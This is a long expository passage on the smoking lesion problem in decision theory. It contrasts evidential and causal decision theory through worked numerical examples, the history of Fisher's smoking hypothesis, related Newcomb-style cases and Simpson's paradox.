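# The smoking lesion problem and how acting on a correlation can destroy it

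## The smoking lesion problem and its origins

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about outcomes. It imagines a world where smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, yet smoking harms nobody. Some people have a lesion, a bodily defect they did nothing to acquire, that both inclines them to smoke and tends to give them cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking but dreads cancer must decide whether to smoke. In the real world, smoking does cause lung cancer.

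Philosophers use the case to contrast two decision rules. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act you expect to cause the best outcome, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. On the usual reading, EDT recommends abstaining, since smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. Many philosophers find it obvious that one should smoke in such a world, and they treat the case as an objection to EDT.

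### What the problem stipulates

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, gave the wording that many later discussions repeat. A woman called Susan is deciding whether to smoke, and the following things hold:

- The lesion tends to cause smoking. It need not compel anyone, so some people with the lesion abstain and some without it smoke.
- The lesion tends to cause lung cancer.
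- Smoking has no effect on cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and the same goes for people without it.
- Susan would rather smoke than not if she is going to get cancer, and she would also rather smoke than not if she isn't.
- She does not know whether she has the lesion. Egan leaves this unsaid, but the puzzle needs it.
- She knows everything else on the list.

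A diagram of the causes has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, but none between smoking and cancer.

Susan's preferences make smoking what decision theorists call a dominant act: it gives her a better outcome than abstaining whichever way the world turns out. But dominance misleads when the act itself affects how the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Susan does not make this mistake, because the third stipulation rules out such an effect in her case.

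Smoking dominates abstaining only if Susan is sure that smoking does not cause cancer. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) consider someone who merely suspects that smoking is harmless. The uncertainty that matters for her is whether smoking causes cancer. Smoking no longer dominates, because it is a catastrophe if it causes cancer and only a small gain if it does not. A reader who feels that Susan ought to abstain may simply have trouble believing that smoking is harmless in the story.

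Egan's wording also leaves open how the lesion leads people to smoke. In a version that a commenter quotes in the online discussion *Counterfactuals Smoking Lesion vs Newcomb's*, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them a fatal lung cancer. In that version, Susan might learn something about whether she has the lesion by asking herself whether she loves smoking. A commenter in another discussion, *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, notes that only some versions let the agent check this and that there is no consensus on which is the real problem. One well-known defence of EDT depends on which version is meant.

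### Evidence without influence

Barometer readings and storms have the same causal structure. Suppose an observer records storms and the readings of a cheap barometer for 100 days. On the 50 days when air pressure is low, the needle falls on 40, a storm comes on 40, and both happen on 32. On the 50 days when pressure is normal, the needle falls on 10, a storm comes on 10, and both happen on 2.

The conditional probability of a storm given a fall in the barometer needle, P(storm | fall), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of a fall. The needle fell on 50 days, and a storm came on 34 of them, so P(storm | fall) = 34/50 = 0.68. On the 50 days when the needle stayed up, there were 16 storms, so P(storm | no fall) = 16/50 = 0.32. A falling needle is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

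Here, low pressure is a common cause, a factor that produces two effects and so makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. In the draft textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum calls this arrangement a causal fork.

On low-pressure days, storms came on 32 of the 40 days when the needle fell and 8 of the 10 when it stayed up, a rate of 0.8 either way. On normal days, they came on 2 of the 10 days when it fell and 8 of the 40 when it stayed up, a rate of 0.2 either way. Once the observer knows the pressure, the needle gives no further information about the storm, so philosophers say that the pressure screens off the needle from the storm. Susan's case has the same structure, with the lesion in place of low pressure, smoking in place of the falling needle and cancer in place of the storm. But unlike the observer, who only reads the needle, Susan decides whether to smoke,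 which complicates the comparison.

The last concept needed is expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and credence is the agent's degree of belief. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In Titelbaum's example, you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and your credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying it is worth 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because of the nuisance. Leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it has 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so you should take it.

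Carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor gives evidence about it, so the probability of rain is the same whether or not you carry one. In Susan's case, the probability of cancer is higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains, even though her smoking has no effect on whether she gets it. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use when weighting outcomes.

### Fisher and the cigarette controversy

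A common cause of smoking and lung cancer was once a serious scientific proposal. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people in hospital for other reasons. They found that the cancer patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers, according to the statistics blog StatsChat (2013). R. A. Fisher, an eminent statistician and geneticist who was a heavy smoker, never accepted that this showed causation.

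Fisher (1957) argued in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, that an association between smoking and lung cancer left two other kinds of explanation open. The supposed effect might be the cause, if an early, pre-cancerous inflammation led people to take up cigarettes. Or a person's genotype might influence both smoking and cancer. Fisher did not claim to have established either explanation, but he objected to "excessive confidence that the solution has already been found". He granted that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become more common over the decades. But he thought smoking could not explain it either, because the disease had risen faster among men while smoking had increased mostly among women.

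Fisher then looked for evidence that genes affect smoking. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among male twins in Germany, 24 per cent of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 per cent of fraternal pairs. A columnist in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on female twins, some of whom had been separated at birth or soon after. Of the identical pairs, 4 of the 27 brought up apart differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 brought up together, so imitation did not seem to explain the similarity.

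The twin figures were decent evidence that genes affect smoking. Fisher expected genes to affect cancer too, since groups that differ in their genes would naturally differ in their diseases, but the figures included no data on cancer. He also had no measure of how strong the two effects would need to be to explain the correlation.

In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues published an argument against explaining the correlation between smoking and lung cancer by a hidden trait, such as a gene. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a hidden trait accounts for the whole difference, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found a gene so strongly associated with smoking. Experiments on animals, including the "smoking beagles" of Duke University, suggested that smoking causes cancer directly, and StatsChat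 reports that much later studies of twins and of measured genotypes found the genetic contribution too small to explain the correlation. Reiss (2015), in *A Pragmatist Theory of Evidence*, uses the 1950s controversy as a case study and argues that a correlation supports several rival hypotheses, including a common cause, and that investigators build a case for one partly by eliminating the others.

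Tobacco companies promoted the genetic explanation. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. But on the usual reading, a customer who believed it and followed evidential decision theory would have quit.

### The hereditary disease, the king and the eggs

Philosophers came to this structure through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor of people's choices, which Robert Nozick introduced to them in 1969. In the same essay, Nozick used a more ordinary case to show what he thought was wrong with treating an act as evidence. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life, and Tom did not have it. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he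 reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to decide on that basis, because Joe cannot change who his father is.

Nozick also saw a weakness in the example. Joe's preference for academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it would be. If so, choosing athletics against his inclination gives him no reassurance. Nozick said that a better example would need a tendency that appears in decisions but cannot be inferred from preferences, and he admitted that he did not see how to fill in the details. Susan's liking for cigarettes raises the same problem.

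In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a letter to David Lewis, a way of calculating expected utility that respects the difference between causing an outcome and being a sign of it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, using King Solomon as one of their illustrations. Solomon wants another man's wife, and taking her would be unjust. He has learned that upbringing and heredity determine whether a king is charismatic, and that uncharismatic kings tend both to act unjustly and to lose their thrones to revolts. The kings' ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not their injustice. If Solomon abstains in order to keep his throne, he makes Joe's mistake. Cases with this structure are sometimes called Solomon problems.

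In 1980 Brian Skyrms gave the structure a medical form involving a lesion. Suppose that hardening of the arteries comes from a lesion in the artery wall, that the lesion also makes people eat more cholesterol, and that the cholesterol is harmless and even slows the lesion. Skyrms held that someone who believed this should accept an offer of eggs Benedict. Refusing would be, in a phrase that Titelbaum quotes, "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms". In 1981 Lewis described a group of such cases, in which the harmless pleasure might be eggs, smoking or loafing, and the hidden condition might be a lesion of an artery, an early cancer or a weak heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these cases by their common name, medical Newcomb problems.

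It is hard to establish who first used smoking in particular as an argument against EDT. Fisher had supplied the material two decades before, and by 1981 Lewis was treating smoking as one of several equally good examples. Egan did not claim to have invented the case. A footnote in his 2007 *Philosophical Review* paper calls it a standard medical Newcomb problem and refers the reader to Gibbard and Harper, to Lewis and to a 1982 book by Ellery Eells. Egan's contribution seems to have been the compact statement and the title "The Smoking Lesion". The title uses the word "lesion", but the description of Susan's situation mentions only "a condition".

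The name "Smoking Lesion" has not always been used for a case against the same theory. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) describes Egan's "Smoking Lesion" in its abstract as a supposed counterexample to CDT. In Egan's own paper, the Smoking Lesion is the case against EDT, and the cases against CDT are the Murder Lesion and the Psychopath Button.

### Gum, cats and cocktails

Smoking is an awkward example because everyone knows that it causes cancer. To follow the problem, a reader has to set aside this true belief, and may not fully manage it. The online essay *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, which defends EDT, reports a general view that the example is unfortunate but the reasoning behind it is sound, and then questions that reasoning.

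Several writers have therefore used a different habit and disease. In a 2010 monograph, Eliezer Yudkowsky used chewing gum, which few readers have settled opinions about. In his version, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the chewing itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of abstainers die of an abscess. Among people without it, 8 per cent of chewers and 11 per cent of abstainers do. Because chewing is protective, the agent has a reason to chew apart from pleasure and doesn't need to weigh enjoyment against survival.

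Another retelling uses toxoplasmosis, an infection with a parasite that breeds in cats and makes infected rodents less afraid of them. Suppose that it also makes people fond of cats, and that you would like to stroke one. Stroking the cat would be a sign that you are infected but would not infect you. Unlike the lesion, this mechanism has some basis in biology. But people really can catch the parasite from cats, so this version needs its own stipulation that stroking the cat carries no risk of infection.

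In Titelbaum's version, smoking is the outcome to be avoided rather than the choice. Someone at a bar wants a third appletini, an apple-flavoured cocktail, but knows that smoking causes cancer and does not want to become a smoker. People with addictive personalities are more likely both to order the third drink and to become smokers. Schmidtz and Wright find the same pattern in theology. On one reading of John Calvin, God's grace settles in advance who goes to heaven, and devoutness is only a side effect of receiving it. Someone who would have more fun at parties then has to decide whether to be devout.

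## Why the two theories give opposite advice

EDT and CDT weight the same outcomes by different probabilities. Putting numbers on Susan's case shows where the two calculations differ and how weak a correlation is enough to make them differ.

### Susan's case in numbers

Suppose that half the population has the lesion. Of the people who have it, 80 per cent smoke and 90 per cent get cancer. Of the people who don't, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Within each group, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, as the story requires. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

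| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Without the lesion | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 370 | 500 | 130 |

So 74 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 26 per cent of abstainers. The rate in the whole population is 50 per cent.

Suppose smoking adds 10 to Susan's utility and cancer subtracts 100. Without cancer, her utility is 10 if she smokes and 0 if she abstains. With cancer, it is −90 if she smokes and −100 if she abstains. Suppose also that Susan adopts the population's percentages as her own credences, which is a substantial assumption.

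### The evidential calculation

EDT weights each outcome by its conditional probability given the act:

EDT value of an act = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Here U stands for utility. For Susan, the two values are:

- Smoking: 0.74 × (−90) + 0.26 × 10 = −64
- Abstaining: 0.26 × (−100) + 0.74 × 0 = −26

EDT therefore recommends abstaining, by a wide margin. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, states the rule this way: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." The formula measures an act's news value. If someone who could foresee Susan's choice told her she would smoke, that would be worse news than hearing she would abstain.

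The formula has no term for causes. If there were no lesion and smoking itself raised the risk of cancer from 26 to 74 per cent, the values would again be −64 and −26. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that a follower of EDT has the same reason to give up smoking whether it causes cancer or only indicates a predisposition to it.

The conditional probabilities have to reflect everything else the agent knows, as Neal (2026) stresses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The figures of 74 and 26 per cent apply if Susan has no other information about whether she has the lesion. If she had already learned this from her craving for cigarettes, the figures would change, and the tickle defence of EDT relies on this change.

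### The causal calculation

In the form that David Lewis gave it in 1981, CDT begins with what he called dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each of these spells out in full how an agent's present acts would and would not affect whatever matters to her. Susan has two to consider. On one, she has the lesion and her chance of cancer is 90 per cent whether or not she smokes. On the other, she doesn't have it and her chance is 10 per cent either way. Writing K for a hypothesis of this kind, the formula is:

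CDT value of an act = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × U(act and K)

Susan may not get cancer even if she has the lesion, so her utility for smoking with the lesion is an average: 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80. The same method gives the other three entries in her table.

| | She has the lesion | She does not have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | 0 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 |

Her credence in each hypothesis is 0.5, so the two values are:

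- Smoking: 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40
- Abstaining: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50

CDT therefore recommends smoking. The margin of 10 is simply what smoking is worth to her.

The CDT result depends on P(K) being Susan's credence in K before she supposes anything about her choice. Lewis insisted on this in a sentence that Neal quotes, and ruled out using the credence in K given the act. Susan's credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. With these weights, the same table gives the EDT values, which are 0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × 0 = −64 for smoking and 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−10) = −26 for abstaining. In Susan's case, the two theories differ only in whether her credence in the lesion changes with the act she is considering.

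A later way of writing CDT uses the notation do(act), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models:

CDT value of an act = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

In this notation, do(smoke) stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains interventions using an equation for each variable that describes how its causes determine it. To intervene on smoking, you delete its equation and substitute a fixed value wherever smoking appears in the others. On a diagram, you erase the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The lesion's equation stays the same because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

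With the arrow gone, smoking carries no information about the lesion, so Susan's credence in the lesion stays at 0.5 under either intervention. Her chance of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether she smokes or not. Her expected utility is 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 for smoking and 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 for abstaining, the same as before.

The two forms agree here because the lesion is the only link between smoking and cancer, and smoking cannot affect the lesion. Lewis's formula keeps her credence in the lesion unchanged by using its unconditional probability, and the intervention does the same by removing the arrow from the lesion to smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the various versions of CDT make equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions, which some special cases do not.

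Sjölander's notation also lets us read the four numbers as averages over people. The two EDT values are the averages for people who in fact smoke and for people who in fact abstain. The smokers do badly because most of them have the lesion. The two CDT values are the averages the whole population would get if something made everyone smoke or made everyone abstain.

CDT assesses how good things would be if Susan performed an act. As Brian Hedden has argued, this is not quite the same as counting up the act's effects. The only effect of Susan's smoking is a gain of 10, but its value is −40 because that figure also includes an expected loss of 50 from a cancer risk she would face anyway.

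The two calculations correspond to two ordinary ways of supposing something, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. If the programme had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we found out that it did succeed, we would conclude that something had stopped him from using them, such as sabotage, because we know he never did. In the same way, if Susan does smoke, she probably has the lesion, but it does not follow that she would be any more likely to have it if she were to smoke.

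### How strong the correlation must be

Let p be the probability of cancer given smoking and q the probability of cancer given abstaining. Since smoking adds 10 and cancer takes away 100, the EDT value of smoking is 10 − 100p and the EDT value of abstaining is −100q. EDT recommends abstaining when −100q is greater than 10 − 100p, which is the same as:

p − q > 0.10

So EDT advises against smoking only if the two chances differ by more than 10 percentage points. In general, the threshold is the value of smoking divided by the value of avoiding cancer. The gap in Susan's case is 48 points, so EDT would recommend smoking only if it were worth more than 48 to her.

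A follower of EDT would abstain even if the lesion's influence on smoking were far weaker than 80 against 20 per cent. If half the population still has the lesion, and a fraction r of carriers and 1 − r of everyone else smoke, the probability of having the lesion is r given smoking and 1 − r given abstaining. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 80 percentage points, so the probability of cancer is 0.8 × (2r − 1) higher given smoking than given abstaining. This difference exceeds 0.10, the threshold for abstaining, when r is above 0.5625. For example, it would be large enough if 57 per cent of carriers and 43 per cent of others smoked.

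In published examples, the difference in cancer risk between smokers and abstainers is usually well above the threshold. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes smoking worth 1 and cancer −10, so its threshold is also 10 points, and it sets the chances of cancer at 80 per cent for smokers and 20 per cent for abstainers. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has a smoking gene and makes smoking worth 5 and cancer −100. Its threshold is 5 points, and the chances of cancer are 65 and 26 per cent. EDT gives −60 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, while under an intervention smoking adds 5.

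CDT also applies the 10-point threshold, but to the difference between the chance of cancer under do(smoke) and the chance under do(abstain). Susan is certain that smoking is harmless, so for her this difference is zero. Someone less certain might give credence h to the rival hypothesis that there is no lesion and that smoking itself raises the risk from 26 to 74 per cent. The causal difference they expect is then 48h points, which exceeds 10 once h is above about 0.21. A follower of CDT who was only 75 per cent confident in a common cause like Fisher's genotype would therefore give up smoking. EDT would value smoking at −64 and abstaining at −26 at every level of confidence, because the two hypotheses predict the same statistics.

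### The dominance argument

Causalists, as philosophers call supporters of CDT, also have an argument for smoking that needs no probabilities at all:

1. Either Susan has the lesion or she does not.
2. If she has it, smoking is better for her than abstaining (−80 against −90).
3. If she does not have it, smoking is again better (0 against −10).
4. Whether she smokes has no effect on whether she has the lesion.
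5. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and the choice between them does not affect which state obtains, one should choose the better act.

Susan should therefore smoke. The argument also works if the two states are cancer and no cancer, since smoking gives her −90 rather than −100 if she gets cancer and 10 rather than 0 if she doesn't. It holds however likely she thinks it is that she has the lesion.

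The student's argument against studying fails because it violates the condition that the act must not affect the state. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a numerical version of the case. Passing is worth 5 without studying and 1 with it, and failing is worth −2 without studying and −8 with it. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20 to 90 per cent, so the expected value of studying is 0.1, compared with −0.6 for not studying.

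### How an evidentialist can answer

Nobody denies that Susan either has the lesion or doesn't. An evidentialist, as supporters of EDT are known, can however divide up the possibilities in another way. Say that Susan's act fits her condition if she smokes and has the lesion, or abstains and doesn't have it. The table then looks like this:

| | Her act fits her condition | Her act does not fit |
|---|---|---|
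| Smoke | −80 | 0 |
| Abstain | −10 | −90 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so dominance doesn't favor either one. The probability of a fit is 0.8 whichever act she supposes she performs, and weighting the columns by 0.8 and 0.2 gives −64 and −26, the EDT values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar redescription of Newcomb's problem and holds that dominance still determines the choice, because the principle applies to a problem if it applies to at least one accurate description of that problem.

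Causalists prefer the table whose states are whether Susan has the lesion, because her smoking cannot change that but does help to determine whether her act fits her condition. Evidentialists prefer the table whose states are whether her act fits her condition, because the probability of a fit is the same given either act, while the probability of the lesion is not. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the whole dispute in these terms. Both sides can use the same formula with unconditional probabilities, provided that the states are independent of the acts, but they disagree about whether this independence is causal or probabilistic.

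An evidentialist can also grant that smoking is better with or without the lesion, as the story stipulates. Smokers do better than abstainers by 10, both among carriers and among non-carriers. Yet smokers do worse overall by 38, because 80 per cent of them are carriers, compared with 20 per cent of abstainers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. An act that is better in each state is certain to have the better average only if the states get the same weights for both acts, and an evidentialist thinks they should not.

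The claim that smoking has no effect on the lesion is another stipulation. Some evidentialists would rather keep causes out of decision theory, because probabilistic independence has an exact definition and causal influence does not. Bertrand Russell wanted to banish the word "cause" from philosophy for being "so inextricably bound up with misleading associations". This may be a reason to prefer EDT as a general theory, but it doesn't help much in Susan's case, because she knows exactly what the causal relations are.

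The two sides do disagree about the dominance principle itself. In a review of Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Weirich (2015) reports that Ahmed accepts dominance reasoning only when the states are evidentially independent of the acts. On this version, the principle doesn't apply to Susan, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. The student's case can't show which version is right, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it, so requiring either causal or evidential independence blocks the bad argument. Weirich, who defends CDT, concludes that an appeal to dominance is not decisive.

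Causalists therefore need another argument. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers one for Newcomb's problem that appeals to a better-informed adviser. Suppose that a doctor has seen a scan of Susan's arteries and wants the best for her. The doctor will want her to smoke whether or not the scan shows the lesion. Susan can work this out without hearing from the doctor, so it seems she should smoke. An evidentialist can reply that the step from "smoke in either case" to "smoke" repeats the dominance argument. But the example makes the evidentialist position look harder to accept, since Susan would be going against what she knows a well-meaning expert would tell her.

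Sjölander proposes comparing the theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow the same one. If the agents' beliefs are accurate, and a theory affects their welfare only through the acts it leads them to choose, CDT never does worse than EDT. With Susan's numbers, the average utility is −40 if everyone smokes and −50 if everyone abstains. The proof is sound, but an evidentialist might not accept the test, because it measures the effects of an intervention, which is what CDT was designed to evaluate.

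### Being sorry to learn what you have done

Evidentialists, in turn, object that CDT tells Susan to do something she would be sorry to learn she had done. Before she chooses, the news that she will smoke is worth −64 to her, and the news that she will abstain is worth −26. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* acknowledges that defenders of CDT must accept that a rational agent sometimes picks a less desirable act when a more desirable one is available. The textbook adds that the evidential view is, on the face of it, more plausible.

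Causalists answer by separating regret about the lesion from regret about smoking. If Susan smokes and concludes that she probably has the lesion, she has reason to be sorry about the lesion but not to wish she had abstained, since she would then have the lesion and no cigarettes. Neal imagines a healthy abstainer taunting a smoker who has cancer, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" The smoker can reply that the lesion is to blame and that the abstainer gave up a pleasure for nothing.

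Ahmed has challenged the idea that "you could have done better" is a good criticism of a choice. As Weirich explains, Ahmed describes a two-stage problem in which an agent makes a choice that a predictor has tried to predict, then bets on whether the prediction was right. A follower of CDT may finish with $25 when a different pair of choices would have earned $75. So if the criticism counts against abstaining, it should count against CDT too. Weirich responds that an agent directly controls each choice as she makes it but never the whole sequence at once, so a principle for single choices need not extend to sequences.

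Ahmed's case of Betting on the Past strengthens the evidentialist complaint. Alice must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Alice is confident that her choice is both free and determined by the past. If she takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. CDT recommends the first bet, because she cannot affect the past and the first bet pays $9 more whether P is true or false. The paper *Causal Decision Theory is false* uses a pair of bets with the same payoffs and argues that CDT is refuted because it recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose.

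Weirich replies on behalf of CDT that if P is false, Alice would have lost even more on the second bet. The smoker's defence is the same, but it is harder to accept here because Alice knows before she bets that the first bet will lose, whereas a smoker may escape cancer, and blames the lesion if she does not.

### Managing the news

In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) made the best-known complaint against EDT, that it "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant acting to get good news about things one can't control. Susan begins with a credence of 50 per cent that she will get cancer. It falls to 26 per cent if she abstains and rises to 74 per cent if she smokes. Her real risk is 90 per cent if she has the lesion and 10 per cent if she doesn't, whether or not she smokes. By abstaining, she therefore gives up 10 to lower her estimate of the risk without lowering the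 risk itself. Causalists object that if she cares about cancer and not about what she believes, she has no reason to make her life worse to suppress the evidence.

The phrase is slightly unfair to EDT because it suggests someone who wants to feel reassured. Susan's calculation assigns utilities only to smoking and cancer, not to her state of mind. A follower of EDT with these utilities would abstain even if she were sure to forget immediately afterwards that she had abstained. In Ahmed's account, news value measures how much you want something to be true, and Susan would prefer to be an abstainer because abstainers are mostly healthy.

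Lewis is right that EDT lets matters outside Susan's control count for or against what she does. Ahmed accepts this charge and defends EDT against it. He argues that people's decision-making is as open to outside influence as their digestion, and that only EDT fully accommodates this fact. The lesion influences Susan's choice, so on his view she should read that choice as she would any other symptom. A causalist can agree that the choice is a symptom and still deny that this gives her a reason to choose differently.

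Even so, Ahmed doesn't think that Susan should abstain. Neal quotes the 2014 book as saying "It seems clear that she should" smoke, and knows of nobody who rejects this verdict. Anyone who wants to keep both the verdict and EDT has to deny that Susan's own credence in cancer would be more than ten points higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains.

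## Population statistics and an agent's own probabilities

Three kinds of number in Susan's case are easy to confuse. The cancer rates of 74 per cent among smokers and 26 per cent among abstainers are frequencies, which a survey could measure. Susan's credences in cancer, given that she smokes and given that she abstains, depend on everything she knows about herself. If an intervention made everyone smoke, or made everyone abstain, the cancer rate would be 50 per cent.

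EDT uses the agent's own credences, so the survey frequencies affect its advice only if Susan adopts them as hers. The verdict against smoking assumed that she does. This is reasonable if she regards herself as a typical member of the population surveyed. But Susan also belongs to many narrower groups, such as people of her age, people who have read about the lesion, and people who calculate expected utilities before deciding whether to smoke. Smoking may be a strong sign of the lesion in some of these groups and no sign of it in others. Choosing which group's statistics to rely on is known as the reference-class problem.

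Mild doubt about whether the survey applies to Susan does not change what EDT recommends. Suppose she has credence w that the survey's correlation holds for people who decide as she does, and credence 1 − w that her choice is unconnected with the lesion. Her credence in cancer is then 48w percentage points higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains. EDT recommends abstaining if this gap is more than 10 points, so she must be about 79 per cent sure that the correlation does not apply to her before EDT recommends smoking. Several writers have tried to give her grounds for being that sure.

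### A vaccine that looks harmful

Simpson's paradox, the kind of reversal already seen in Susan's case, shows how badly a survey can mislead someone who adopts its figures without thinking about who was in it. In the online discussion of *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a critic of EDT used an imaginary vaccine as an example, and another commenter corrected the arithmetic. A fifth of the population is at high risk of an infection. The vaccine lowers the risk for everyone, but high-risk people know their situation and are much more likely to seek it out. In a population of 20,000, the corrected figures are:

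| | Vaccinated | Infected | Rate | Unvaccinated | Infected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 27 | 9% | 15,700 | 1,727 | 11% |
| High risk | 1,700 | 510 | 30% | 2,300 | 920 | 40% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 537 | 26.9% | 18,000 | 2,647 | 14.7% |

Vaccinated people catch the infection almost twice as often as unvaccinated people, although the vaccine helps both high-risk and low-risk people. This is because 85 per cent of vaccinated people are at high risk, compared with 13 per cent of the unvaccinated.

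Suppose a parent must decide whether to vaccinate a child without knowing which group the child is in. If the parent adopts the bottom row as credences, EDT recommends refusing the vaccine. If the parent then learns the child's group, EDT recommends the vaccine, whichever group it is. The statistician Melvin Novick called advice that changes once the patient's group is known "ridiculous" (quoted in Pearl 2013, *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*).

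But the parent has no good reason to adopt the bottom row. Its figures come from people who knew their own risk and acted on it. A parent who doesn't know the child's group can't act on it, so choosing the vaccine is no evidence that the child is at high risk. The parent's credence that the child is at high risk should be 20 per cent given either choice, which makes the chances of infection:

- With the vaccine: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 30% = 13.2%
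- Without it: 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 40% = 16.8%

EDT therefore recommends the vaccine both before and after the parent learns the child's group. These are also the chances under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the general formula, in which X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the subgroup:

P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over all Z, of P(Y | X and Z) × P(Z)

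The formula weights each subgroup by its share of the whole population, whereas the bottom row of the table weights it by its share of the people who made a particular choice.

The formula is valid only for some causal structures, and the table does not show which structure produced the data. Suppose the treatment is a drug and the rows are low and high blood pressure measured afterwards. If the drug raises blood pressure, it moves people into the row where illness is common. Taking it would then increase the overall risk from 14.7 to 26.9 per cent, and a patient should refuse it. Pearl uses blood pressure to argue that opposite decisions can be right for identical data. He shows that an act that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the act doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups.

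EDT can give the right advice about both the vaccine and the drug if the agent has the right credence in each subgroup given each act, but the agent needs to know more than the frequencies to get those credences. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* accepts that a parent who knows only the frequencies should refuse the vaccine, and should even commit in advance to refusing it after learning the child's group. This seems less absurd given how little the parent is supposed to know, but real parents know much more.

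The vaccine parent's reasoning doesn't work for Susan. People's risk group affected whether they got vaccinated because they knew which group they were in. The lesion can influence Susan's choice even though she doesn't know whether she has it, so her ignorance doesn't make her choice independent of the lesion.

### Smoking and deciding to smoke

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* (2012) argues mainly that Susan's decision does not provide the same evidence as the smoking recorded in a survey. It begins with a farmer who wants rain for the crops. A wet lawn is evidence of rain, and turning on the sprinklers is certain to wet the lawn. Critics of EDT suggest that under EDT the farmer should turn them on.

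That advice does not follow, because one fact can be evidence for a second, and the second for a third, without the first being evidence for the third. Learning that a die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3. Learning that it has landed on a two makes an even number certain but rules out a four. The farmer's decision depends on the probability of rain given that the sprinklers are on, and anyone who has used sprinklers knows that this is no higher than usual.

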